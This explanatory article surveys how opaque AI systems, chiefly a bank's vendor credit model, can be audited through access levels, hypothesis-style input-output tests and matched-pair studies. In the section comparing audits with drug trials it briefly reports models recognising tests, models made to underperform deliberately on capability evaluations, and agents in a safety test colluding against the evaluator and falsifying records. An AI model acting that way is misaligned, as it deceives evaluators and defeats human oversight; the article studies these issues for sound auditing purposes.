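# Testing and Auditing Black-Box AI Systems: Input-Output Testing, Scenario Analysis and Microsimulation

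## What a black-box AI system is, and what it means to audit one

A black-box AI system is one that people must judge without being able to see or understand its internal workings. They can observe the inputs (a loan application, a photograph, a typed request) and the outputs (a refusal, a name, a paragraph of text), but they cannot follow the steps between them. The label depends on the observer, so a model can be a black box to the bank that uses it but not to the company that built it.

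Auditing a system means assessing it against stated criteria from outside the team that built it. An auditor who cannot look inside the system has to work from its behaviour. In input-output testing, the auditor chooses inputs, records the outputs and draws conclusions only from these. Scenario analysis tests a system under specified circumstances, chosen for their importance rather than their frequency. Microsimulation computes the effect of a rule or model on each member of a simulated population and adds up the results. Many general guidelines for managing AI risk existed by 2024, and several financial institutions interviewed for the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence Specific Cybersecurity Risks In The Financial Services Sector* said they were using them to develop their own frameworks.

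### Why a system may be opaque

Some models are too complex for anyone to follow. Suppose a bank's own data scientists build a deep neural network to score loan applicants. They have the training data, the code and every parameter (the numbers that training adjusts), but they still cannot trace a refusal back to its causes. A linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so a clerk could redo the sum by hand. In a deep network, thousands of parameters interact in non-linear ways, and in a large language model billions do. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how financial regulators might handle such models, cites research suggesting that people can grasp only about seven rules at once. More disclosure would not help this bank, but a simpler model would, such as a decision tree short enough to read, though it might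 be less accurate. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests that insurers consider simpler models where the risks are high or the tools for explaining a complex model are weak.

Other systems are opaque because their owners keep the workings secret. Travellers who used Trivago, a hotel-comparison site, could not see why one hotel ranked above another. Australia's competition regulator inspected the ranking algorithms and found that they favoured hotels paying Trivago higher commissions over those offering the cheapest rates. The case appears in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper by four UK regulators. A legal right to inspect a system overcomes this kind of secrecy. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, for example, can demand data and code from businesses when it opens an investigation.

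The terms of a purchase can also prevent a buyer from seeing how a system works. For example, a bank might buy a credit-scoring model from a vendor. Bank staff submit an applicant's income, debts and repayment history, and the vendor's server returns a decision to approve or decline. The contract gives the bank no code, training data or account of the method, and not even the score behind the decision. The bank has black-box access, meaning it is allowed only to send the system inputs and record its outputs.

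The case is invented but ordinary. Smaller financial firms told the U.S. Department of the Treasury that they rely solely on outside providers for AI because they lack the staff and expertise to build their own. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, half the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from third parties. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other federal agencies, warns that a vendor may withhold code, data or methodology, but still advises the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance. The bank can study performance from outside, but what it can learn about the design and development data depends on what the vendor will share.

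This bank's remedy is to negotiate the terms of the contract before signing it. The Treasury suggests asking vendors to describe how they develop and maintain a model, explain its effects on customers, name any other company's models inside it, and give notice of changes. These terms would not give the bank access to the model itself, but notice of changes is important because an unannounced update can make earlier test results worthless. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter, saying that a firm must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose unless it fully understands the model.

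More than one of these causes can apply to the same system. If the vendor's model is a deep neural network, a contract that gave the bank every parameter would solve the access problem, but the model's complexity would still make it hard to understand.

### Interpretability and explainability

Interpretability is the extent to which a person can understand the mechanism by which a model reaches its outputs. Explainability is the extent to which a person can be given a usable reason for a particular output. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues make the same distinction: asking why a model recommended accepting a credit application is a request for an explanation, while asking how it worked out that a property should not be insured is a question about mechanism. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the two words the other way round, so it helps to check which convention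 each document follows before comparing them.

If people can interpret a model, they can also explain it. For example, anyone can read a short decision tree from top to bottom and report which branch an applicant followed. But a model that can be explained isn't always interpretable, because analysts can produce explanations after the fact for models that nobody can read. SHAP divides responsibility for a prediction among the inputs, such as income and credit history. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an application, runs them through the model, and fits a simple model to the results. A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change that would have altered the decision. For example, it might show that a lender would have offered a loan to an applicant earning £30,000 if they had earned £45,000.

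The bank in the example could find that last kind of explanation itself by resubmitting the same application with higher and higher incomes until the decision changed. This would give the customer a reason they could act on, but the bank still would not know how the model weighs income against everything else on the form.

Explanations made after the fact may misdescribe what the model did, and a small change to the application can produce a drastically different explanation. There is also no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that a misleading explanation can look plausible. This is probably the worst fault, because people are unlikely to investigate a reason that sounds right. A counterfactual is more reliable than the others in one respect, because the bank can check it by submitting the altered application and seeing what the model decides.

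### Testing, validation and audit

Bankers have for years drawn fairly precise distinctions between testing, validation and audit. In the Federal Reserve's guidance, testing is part of development. The people who build a model check that it performs as intended, for example on data from a later period than its training data. Validation is an organisation's own check that a model is sound and fit for its intended use. It covers the model's design and assumptions, a comparison of its outputs with what later happened, and continued monitoring once the model is in service. Internal auditors generally examine whether the bank's practices for managing models are rigorous and whether people follow them. They don't repeat the testing or validation, so they could do their job properly without ever submitting an application to the model.

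Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define an AI audit as the systematic evaluation of an AI system, its development and its behaviour against predetermined criteria. In practice, people use "audit" for work of very different scope. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* traces one meaning to social science, where researchers send out identical job applications under different names and compare the replies. This kind of audit uses inputs and outputs to test one hypothesis, such as racial bias. The other meaning comes from finance and implies a broad inspection for compliance with rules, which normally needs the cooperation of whoever runs the system. For the most capable AI models, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, include "deep, secure access to non-public information" in their definition, so testing a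 chatbot only through its public website would not count as a frontier AI audit.

An audit's conclusions depend heavily on its stated criteria, as shown by the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compared the tool's predictions with what happened over two years and reported racial disparities in false positives, meaning people marked as high risk who did not reoffend. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated, so that a given score corresponded to the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, use the case to argue that auditors can reach conflicting conclusions from the same data if fairness is not clearly specified. An auditor of the bank's credit model would have to choose between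 such definitions before running any tests.

In the bank's case, the vendor would generally test the model as its developer, and the bank, as the firm deploying it, would validate it and monitor its performance. A hired auditor assesses whatever the contract specifies. New York City, for example, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get a bias audit from an independent auditor every year. A regulator can compel answers that nobody else can get, and in Britain the Financial Conduct Authority can also commission a report from an outside expert. Researchers and journalists can test a system without being invited, but they have to do it without help. In their *Gender Shades* study, for example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran labelled photographs through facial-analysis services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ and found that all three misclassified the gender of darker-skinned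 women most often.

Researchers define "third party" auditors differently. Cen and Alur use the term only for auditors the audited organisation has not hired, such as regulators and journalists, and call a hired firm "external". Brundage and colleagues count hired firms as third parties, but worry that payment could affect their independence.

Any audit describes the system as it was at the time. Developers retrain some models weekly or daily, and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum warns that earlier performance figures may not hold after retraining.

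### Levels of access

What these people can find out depends on how much access they have to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the levels of access used in the table for the bank's credit model.

| Access | What the auditor receives | What the auditor can do | In the bank example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Run test sets; search by trial and error for inputs that cause failures | Submit applications and read decisions |
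| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | Use those probabilities to guide the search for failures | See how close each refused applicant came to approval |
| White-box | The model's weights, internal activations and architecture | Compute which small changes move the output most; study the mechanism; retrain the model to expose dormant behaviour | Trace how the model combines income with other inputs |
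| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, internal test results | Look for flaws in the data and method; design better-aimed tests | Learn that the training data held few young borrowers |

Outside-the-box access is separate from the other three kinds, not a higher level of them. An auditor can have all of a model's weights without knowing anything about the data that produced them, or have full documentation without ever having run the model. For developers who fear leaks, Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets auditors run any analysis on a model but not copy its parameters.

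Access to a system tends to depend on an auditor's institutional position. In Vadlamani and colleagues' scheme, internal teams typically have white-box access, trusted outside auditors have grey-box access, regulators have either of the two, and independent researchers and ordinary users have only black-box access. This scheme fits a company that built its own model, but not the bank, whose validation staff work for the firm using the model yet can see no more of its workings than a journalist could. Unlike the journalist, they can use the bank's records of which approved borrowers later repaid, though these records have no repayment data for applicants the model turned down. Researchers disagree about how much access is enough. Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit, while Casper and colleagues consider it too little for a rigorous one.

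### How a language-model agent differs

The credit model's input is a form with fixed fields, and its output is one of two answers. A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its inputs and outputs are much harder to define, especially when it works as an agent, carrying out a task through tools such as a browser or an email account.

Suppose the bank gave its loan applications to such an agent. The input could then be any text, including the applicant's covering letter and whatever documents the agent opened, so a tester could not list the fields or vary them one at a time. The same application might also pass one day and fail the next because, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues explain, language models choose each word partly by a random draw from the likely candidates. A tester would have to run each case many times and report how often it passed.

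The agent would also act before it gave a recommendation. It might read bank statements, query a credit bureau and email the applicant's employer, with each step affecting the next. If the email disclosed the applicant's debts, it would harm the applicant even if the final recommendation looked sensible, and a tester who recorded only the recommendation would miss that harm. The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from their 2026 guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving", and told banks to use their own risk management and governance to determine suitable controls.

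## The case for judging an opaque model by its behaviour

A bank that cannot see inside the credit model it has bought still has to decide whether to use it. The argument for letting tests settle the matter has four premises:

1. Those responsible for a model often cannot inspect its internals, or could not understand them if they did.
2. What matters to the people affected is what the system does.
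3. Testers can observe what it does by choosing inputs and recording outputs.
4. Behaviour on the chosen cases supports claims about behaviour on other cases.

If all four are true, behavioural tests can justify a decision to use, restrict or reject a model that nobody has looked inside.

People already work this way in some fields. Physicists have used Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity by repeating a calculation many times with random inputs, even when the simulations were too complicated for anyone to follow in practice. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, recalls that the philosopher Paul Humphreys saw about thirty years ago that the same reasoning might apply to neural networks. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, compare AI systems to surgeons. A hospital needs evidence that a surgeon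 is competent at a particular kind of work, a record of outcomes, and a way to withdraw permission if the outcomes turn bad, but not a theory of how the surgeon thinks. The comparison supports a weaker conclusion than the four premises do, because passing an exam is only one of the protections for a surgeon's patients.

### Opacity as a choice

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, rejects the first premise. Every system has designers or operators who judged it fit for some purpose, and outsiders can ask them why. If a company says nobody can know why its software behaves as it does, in Kroll's view the company either chose to build something it could not check or chose not to share what it knows. Kroll attributes opacity to the power that a system's controllers have over the people it affects, and calls the use of inadequate technology "malpractice".

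On this view, the bank should ask its vendor how it set the model's requirements, which alternatives it rejected and how it knows that the finished model meets them. Kroll calls this knowledge of a system's design and goals "intensional" understanding, as distinct from the "extensional" understanding that comes from measuring inputs, outputs and outcomes. Outsiders can seldom get design records, so Kroll recommends audits much like those that defenders of the first premise want. Kroll also thinks that careful validation and experiment make software far more understandable than detailed accounts of its mechanism do.

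Kroll's argument is weaker for language models. A developer can document the data and training method it chose, but these records do not list what the model learned to do. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that even when a developer publishes a model's weights, it is hard to establish the model's capabilities or predict its behaviour.

Brandon Garrett and Cynthia Rudin, a law professor and a computer scientist at Duke University, think that people making high-stakes decisions should not use models they cannot read. Schwartz (2025), in *Ensuring Responsible AI Adoption in Financial Services*, summarises the four demands in their article "Testing AI" (2024), which concerns AI that governments use in regulation and law enforcement:

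- Independent performance testing. People with no financial stake should assess the training data, the test data, the model and its application to specific cases.
- Shared code and data. Developers should let outsiders test with both, under restrictions or court orders if the data are sensitive.
- Disclosed results. Testers should publish what they find in full.
- Interpretable models. Users should be able to understand how the model reached its result in an individual case.

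Independent testers, shared data and published results would improve behavioural testing. Only the demand for interpretable models conflicts with judging a system by its behaviour alone. The main reason for that demand is that criminal justice records are full of errors, and *The Right to a Glass Box* (Garrett and Rudin, 2024) argues that judges and lawyers cannot detect those errors through an opaque model. *AI and Criminal Procedure Rights* (Garrett, Carriquiry and colleagues, 2024) reports that typing errors in the inputs to black-box reoffending models have led to catastrophic decisions. This is a strong point, because the model may do exactly what its developers intended with a mistyped number, and a test on clean data would not reveal the problem.

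They go too far, though, in saying that black-box AI is "not susceptible to any statistical validation". In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru measured the error rates of AI systems without seeing inside them.

Schwartz, writing for the Center for the Study of Financial Market Evolution, wants the Federal Reserve to apply the four-part test to the models that banks use to calculate regulatory capital, the money they must hold against losses. Banks can use their own models, but must follow a standard method if it produces a higher requirement. Schwartz expects some banks to object over confidentiality and cost, and suggests phasing the test in. The test does not transfer perfectly, because a defendant needs to know the reasons for a risk score to challenge it, and nobody is in that position when a bank calculates its capital. The case for an interpretable capital model therefore depends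 on whether it would help examiners find weaknesses that testing would miss.

### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

Garrett and colleagues say that nothing "will be lost in performance" if regulators require interpretable models. They limit this claim to predictive AI, excluding large language models. Recent evidence mostly supports the claim for data that fit in a table, such as loan applications, provided the developer picks the right interpretable model.

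*XNNTab* (2025) shows how much the choice of interpretable model matters. It compares three interpretable models with three opaque ones on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.36, a decision tree 0.93 and the paper's own interpretable neural network 0.96, while XGBoost, a widely used opaque method, scored 0.97. XGBoost scored highest of the six models on all but one dataset, but the interpretable network was within about 0.02 of it on six datasets and 0.06 below it on the other.

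*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports an even smaller gap across 55 datasets. Its models predict by comparing a new case with known examples, and they show how much weight each example received. They averaged about 82.8% accuracy, against 83.3% for the best version of the opaque model they build on, and the difference was not statistically significant. A real gap of that size would mean about 5,000 more wrong decisions per million. The models are only partly readable, because a deep network still determines which examples are similar.

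Interpretability has other drawbacks. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, ran 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce the simplest models took much longer to train. For tasks that sort cases into two classes, such as approving or refusing a loan, no method was consistently best and a dataset's characteristics did not predict which would be, so the bank would have to try several.

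In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a written statement for the US Senate, Rudin says that a model small enough to fit on an index card can match deep learning for bail, parole and many healthcare decisions, but accepts that language generation benefits from very complex models. Defenders of behavioural testing can therefore reply that requiring interpretable models is not a workable solution for a chatbot or an agent.

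Researchers have started to weaken this reply. *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text* (2025) describes a classifier for clinical notes that adds up a separate contribution from each part of the text. The classifier matched an ordinary language model on one dataset and scored 0.02 and 0.03 lower on two others, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, went further and built Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter general language model. They labelled a huge body of text with more than 33,000 concepts that people can recognise, then trained the model to pass its predictions through a layer of these concepts, so that a user can see exactly how much each one contributed to a word. Part of each prediction still comes from a remainder that the known concepts do not cover. Steerling-8B came within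 about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Interpretable language models therefore exist, but Steerling-8B cannot yet replace the strongest systems, since it trails even other models of its own size.

Buyers weigh more than accuracy and interpretability. In *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed twenty finance professionals, who treated accuracy and legal compliance as prerequisites. Without those, they regarded a system as a liability however transparent it was. Cost and speed then determined whether a system that met both was practical.

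For a credit model, then, opacity is usually avoidable, and the first premise describes a choice made by the vendor and the bank. A transparent model would still need testing. Reading a decision tree shows which applicants it will approve, but only repayment records can show whether those applicants repay.

### Why the law asks for reasons

Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for a living, states the second premise bluntly in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on the blog mathbabe. O'Neil argues that an auditor should find out whether a system is harming people, for instance by treating black patients badly, and leave it to the engineers who have to fix the problem to find its cause. O'Neil does not mind how a model reasons as long as it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, and considers explanations of algorithms "almost always nonsense".

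Judging a model by its behaviour is a reasonable way to decide whether a lender may use it, but it does little to help a particular applicant. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because a credit bureau has put somebody else's debt on her file. The model may be accurate overall and treat men and women equally, but refusing her the loan is still a mistake. If the bank tells her that her debts were the reason, she can check the file and have it corrected.

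US law entitles her to that information. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in a circular that this duty applied equally to lenders using black-box algorithms. The Bureau withdrew the circular in 2025, but the duty is still law, since the circular had only interpreted it. New York City's bias audits of hiring tools give an individual much less. Konrad and colleagues point out that such an audit can report a disparity between groups without offering a rejected candidate any useful way to challenge the decision.

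The stakes are higher when a government makes the decision. Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the case of Francisco Arteaga, whom a facial recognition system matched to footage of a robbery. The trial court ordered prosecutors to disclose the system's design and operation, and Arteaga spent nearly four years in pre-trial detention trying to get the information. He could have learned from a published error rate how often the system makes mistakes, but not whether it had made one in his case. Garrett argues that the US Constitution entitles people to meaningful notice before a government takes away their liberty or property, and that black-box systems don't provide it.

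Testers can sometimes recover reasons from behaviour. *Algorithmic Accountability in Context* describes how an analyst can study a system's inputs and outputs and build a simple set of readable rules that reproduces its decisions. The bank could also look for a counterfactual explanation, which is a change to the application that would have reversed the decision. But several changes might each do this, such as a higher income, a smaller debt or a longer credit history. All of them would be true of the model's behaviour, so the bank would have to choose which to put in the letter, and a lender that wanted to avoid complaints could choose the least embarrassing one.

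### What outputs leave out

A credit model's output is easy to record, but some systems' outputs are hard to judge. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a finding by Singapore's financial regulator that for some newer uses of generative AI, testers may struggle to find correct answers to compare the outputs with. If an agent summarises an applicant's finances, for example, there is no reference answer, and two experienced loan officers might disagree about whether the summary is fair.

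A system's effects on people also extend beyond its outputs. Kroll imagines a credit-scoring system that underrates a minority group. Raising the whole group's scores would make the outputs look fairer. But if the system cannot identify which members are likely to repay, the lender may approve people who are unlikely to, and more of the group will default. A tester who counted only approvals would report an improvement even though the group ended up worse off.

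Auditors who judge a system by its behaviour often need data as well as permission to submit inputs. O'Neil prefers to use all the available historical data on how a system treated real people rather than rely on invented cases. The company has to provide those records, either voluntarily or because a regulator insists. Similarly, Garrett and colleagues note that outsiders can repeat a study with new data of their own, but need the original data and code to reproduce the original result.

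### Generalising from tests

Even a clean test leaves some statistical uncertainty, because testers can try only a sample of cases. The untested cases may also differ from the tested ones in ways that matter, which is a more serious problem for the fourth premise.

Kroll gives the example of a credit model that learns to judge borrowers by the quality of their clothes. Well-dressed people tend to have higher incomes, so the model could do well when tested on past applicants. Once borrowers discovered the rule, they could dress up for the application, so the correlation would stop holding and the model's accuracy would fall. Someone able to read the model could have rejected it beforehand, which makes this one of the better arguments for interpretability. A tester could also have found the flaw by changing only the clothes, but would have needed to suspect it first.

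Ability on one task can also be a poor guide to ability on a similar one. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which management consultants used GPT-4. They worked faster and better on many tasks, but on one complex task they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those working without it. Newer, more capable models may handle that task well, but it is still hard to predict where a model will fail. Konrad and colleagues conclude that institutions should authorise a specific use of a model, never the model in general. A bank that had tested a model on personal loans would then need new evidence before using it for mortgages.

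### The comparison with medicines

A drug regulator can approve a medicine because trials show that it works, even if nobody knows how. Doctors have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades, and researchers still disagree about its mechanism. Computational techniques with no theoretical grounding can also outperform existing medical practice, according to a policy brief by the Spanish business school Esade (2024).

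In a typical trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the new medicine or to a comparison treatment. The two groups should then be alike in other respects, so a difference in recovery is evidence that the medicine caused it. The regulator then approves the medicine for a stated condition and dose, watches for side effects and can withdraw approval. A bank could similarly compare a new credit model with its existing one, approve the new one for one type of loan and monitor defaults.

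The comparison works best when everyone agrees on what success means. *Artificial intelligence, machine learning and health systems* reports a Harvard working group's view that statistical evidence from trials might be enough for well-defined problems, but contrasts these with clinical practice, where objectives are not always clear. Predicting whether a borrower will repay is a well-defined problem, unlike acting as a bank's general assistant.

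The comparison with drug trials fails in at least two ways. One is that manufacturers make a medicine to a fixed formula, so a ten-year-old trial is still evidence about today's tablets. The bank's test results may not stay valid nearly as long, because the vendor can update its model at any time.

A drug also does not respond to being tested, but patients do, so researchers give some of them a placebo and conceal who received what. A tester of a language model would have to conceal the test from the model, which is difficult. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues of whether models could tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. They also cite work by van der Weij and colleagues showing that developers can prompt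 or train language models to do badly on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities. Depp, in *Certified Uncertain*, an essay for a US advocacy group, describes an OpenAI safety test in which agents told to work alone found one another, organised against the evaluator and learned to falsify parts of the record.

Medicine is also a less reassuring precedent than it seems. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Only 62 of the approval documents (9%) included a study to track the device's performance after it went on sale. Regulators especially need that follow-up when they rely on trials because they do not understand how a device works.

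### Safeguards for models that banks cannot explain

Banking supervisors have traditionally wanted to understand a model as well as see its results. When the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, first proposed letting banks use their own models to calculate capital, it warned that a black box that bank staff did not understand well would not inspire confidence. In September 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published the paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, who were expressing their own views. They compared five countries' guidelines for bank models with what complex AI can offer, and found several requirements that such models would struggle to meet.

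| What the rules ask for | Why complex AI makes it difficult |
|---|---|
| An account of how the model reached an outcome | So many parameters interact that nobody can conclusively trace the output to particular inputs |
| Independent validation of the model's conceptual soundness | A vendor may refuse to explain how the model works or how it trained it |
| Directors and managers who understand the model well enough to challenge it | People may be unable to follow the model even with full documentation |
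| A set procedure for model changes | Some models update automatically, and it is unclear what counts as a change |
| Plausible and intuitive results, for some capital models | A model can give a counterintuitive estimate that turns out to be better |

Under the guidelines, banks should also apply the requirements most strictly to their riskiest models. A lack of explainability can itself raise a model's risk rating, so the requirement to explain a model is strictest for those that banks are least able to explain.

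Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest letting banks use some of these models anyway. A bank would first have to justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones across a variety of scenarios. If the complex model were "unambiguously and significantly better" and fell only slightly short on explainability, supervisors could relax the requirement in return for other safeguards. These include frequent tests of whether outputs stay consistent, some by third parties, as well as continued monitoring, stronger human oversight and tighter control of data. Automatic circuit breakers would stop the bank from using the model in extreme conditions, and the bank would have to be ready to drop the model quickly from its most consequential uses.

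Consistency tests are the weakest of these, because a model that underestimates the same risk every time would pass. Monitoring is better, but loans can take years to go bad, and a model used only in a strong economy has not been tested on the hardest cases. For capital models, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose limits that do not depend on anyone noticing an error. Supervisors could allow complex AI only for certain kinds of risk, or set a stricter output floor, which limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement. With the floor, the bank would still hold a minimum amount of capital even if its model were badly wrong.

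Garrett and Rudin's test would rule out this compromise, since it requires every model to be interpretable. But the two positions may differ little in practice. If interpretable models match opaque ones on loan data, few complex credit models will be significantly better, and supervisors will rarely have grounds to relax the rules.

Konrad and colleagues would accept an opaque model if its deployment has six safeguards: a defined area of use, a way to check outputs, monitoring, a responsible party, a route of appeal and a plan for withdrawal. Each scores 1 if present and 0 if missing, and the lowest score decides the result, so an excellent test record cannot make up for having no appeal process. When they rated US credit regulation on these six points, it did well on responsibility and appeals and worst on monitoring. Applicants who are refused credit can learn why, but the public usually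 cannot find out whether a lender's model is getting worse or what would make the lender stop using it.

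## Testing inputs and outputs

Suppose the application form for the bank's credit model has a box for the applicant's title, and the bank wants to know whether the model treats "Mr" and "Ms" alike. A tester with black-box access could find out in six steps:

1. State a claim that could be false. "The model is fair" is too vague for any result to contradict. "Changing the title makes no material difference to the approval rate" can turn out to be wrong.
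2. Choose the inputs. The tester draws 2,000 real applications at random and makes two copies of each, one with each title.
3. Fix a tolerance. The bank decides how large a gap counts as material, say 2 percentage points, and how much risk of a wrong verdict it will accept. It does this before seeing any results, so that nobody can move the threshold to suit them.
4. Run the test. The tester submits all 4,000 applications to the same version of the model and records every reply, including errors.
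5. Compute the uncertainty. Another 2,000 applications would have given a slightly different gap, so the tester works out what range of true gaps is consistent with the results.
6. Decide. The model passes if the whole range is within the tolerance and fails if the whole range is outside it. If the range includes the tolerance, the test is inconclusive.

### An audit as a hypothesis test

Cen and Alur treat this procedure as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a null hypothesis, a claim that stands unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it. The auditor can presume that the model complies, with the null hypothesis that the gap is at most 2 points, or that it doesn't, with the null hypothesis that the gap is more than 2 points. Cen and Alur compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption because whoever wants to overturn it has the burden of proof.

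The auditor's choice of presumption affects how much companies disclose. A company presumed compliant gains nothing by handing over data, since weak evidence leaves the presumption in place. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the company has to provide enough evidence to clear itself.

New York City's rules for hiring tools call for enough historical data to make a bias audit "statistically significant", but they don't specify a null hypothesis. A test can produce significant evidence against a null hypothesis but never for it. If the auditor presumes that a tool is unbiased, and it is, more data will produce a significant result only by chance. The rules also don't say what period the data must cover. Cen and Alur point out that an employer who benefits from presuming the tool unbiased therefore has a reason to supply as little data as possible.

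An auditor can wrongly fail a model that complies (a false positive) or wrongly pass one that does not (a false negative). Auditors commonly cap the false positive rate, often at 5%, and then look for the test that gives the fewest false negatives. The cap applies to each test separately, so an auditor who checks 20 properties of a faultless model at 5% each should expect about one false positive. Repeating an audit every year causes the same problem. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests.

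### Why auditors need at least black-box access

Cen and Alur consider what an auditor could learn from a system's training data, its training procedure, its untrained structure, or the trained model itself. Models that share the same data, procedure or structure may still differ in accuracy and fairness, so an auditor can't tell from any of these three how the finished model behaves. Cen and Alur conclude that an auditor must at least be able to query the trained model. They compare black-box access to being allowed to crash-test a car without inspecting its parts.

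Black-box access also has practical advantages. It reveals no code or data, so companies have less reason to refuse it. Auditors can try cases that have not happened yet, and they can reuse a test after the developer changes the model's design. They can also query a model thousands of times. Testing a company's recruiters this way would take too much of their time, and the recruiters could hide their real preferences. However, some systems behave differently under audit, so Cen and Alur go too far in saying that the results are guaranteed to match a model's behaviour in practice.

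Querying a system is not always enough to audit it. Around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. A tester who saw only the feed would have had to notice this pattern before questioning the weighting, which an auditor could have done immediately by reading the formula.

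### Choosing the inputs

The simplest design is to draw real cases at random. If the bank submits a random 1,000 of last year's applications and the model approves about half, its approval rate for all such applicants is probably within 3 percentage points of the sample's rate. A random sample shows how often something happens in ordinary use, but not why. If the model approves more men than women, the reason may be that the men in the sample had higher incomes. A type of applicant that makes up one in 1,000 will also appear only about once, which is too few to test how the model treats that type.

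New York City's rules make historical data the default and allow test data only if there are too few records. They also forbid auditors from guessing a candidate's race or sex, so an employer that never asked for this information may have thousands of records but too few usable ones. A tester without suitable records can invent applications or build them from a simulated population.

In a sensitivity test, the tester changes one input and keeps the rest fixed. For example, the bank could raise an applicant's income until the model approves an application it had refused. Repeating this for several hundred applicants is worthwhile because income may matter more for people with large debts. The main danger is creating impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years of repayments, because the model's decisions about them mean little.

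Cen and Alur describe a stricter version of this idea from fairness research, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly. The difference between two outputs must not exceed a fixed multiple of the difference between the inputs. This requirement is sensible for a model that returns scores, but a model that only approves or declines will generally break it at the cut-off, where one more pound of income can reverse the decision.

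Testers can also check a relation that must hold between outputs. In a loan-scoring system, for example, a higher income should never lower an applicant's score or turn an approval into a refusal if everything else is equal. This check works even when nobody knows the correct output for any applicant.

*Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) gives the example of a flight-search site that says it ranks flights by price. If the site ever lists an expensive flight above a cheaper one, that single pair proves the statement false. If the auditor finds no such pair, the statement could still be false, because auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. An auditor can typically make a few hundred queries, while a small colour image consists of about 150,000 numbers, any of which can vary.

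Le Merrer and colleagues, who write mainly about French law, think that a counterexample like this is easier to use in court than an auditor's reconstruction of how a system works. But the rule being tested has to be precise. An auditor can check whether a site shows advertisements to children under nine, but "shocking" videos are too loosely defined for this kind of test. A judge may also reject the evidence if the auditor had no right to use the personal data in the test.

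### Matched pairs

A matched-pair test submits two inputs that differ in one respect and compares the outputs. Social scientists developed the method to detect discrimination by people. They could not rely on surveys because respondents tend to give socially acceptable answers (Gaddis 2017, *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences*).

*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) begins its history of auditing in the 1940s and 1950s, when US civic groups and researchers worked together to document discrimination. No statute protected civil rights at the time, so they had to rely on persuasion. In the 1960s, British researchers hired professional actors to attend job interviews, according to the encyclopedia article *Correspondence Tests*. In the 1970s, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large audits in which testers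 looked for homes in person. The results showed widespread discrimination against Black tenants and buyers, and influenced federal policy.

Even two carefully matched people differ in ways that nobody records. Written applications largely avoid this problem and are also cheaper. In the best-known study, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with fictitious CVs. CVs with typically white names received about 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

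The paired applications may differ in more than the researcher intended, because a name may suggest social class as well as race. These studies also usually cover only one stage of a longer process. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 hiring studies, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer. The review found substantial further discrimination after the callback. Similarly, a matched-pair test of the bank's model would not show whether loan officers override its decisions more often for some customers than for others.

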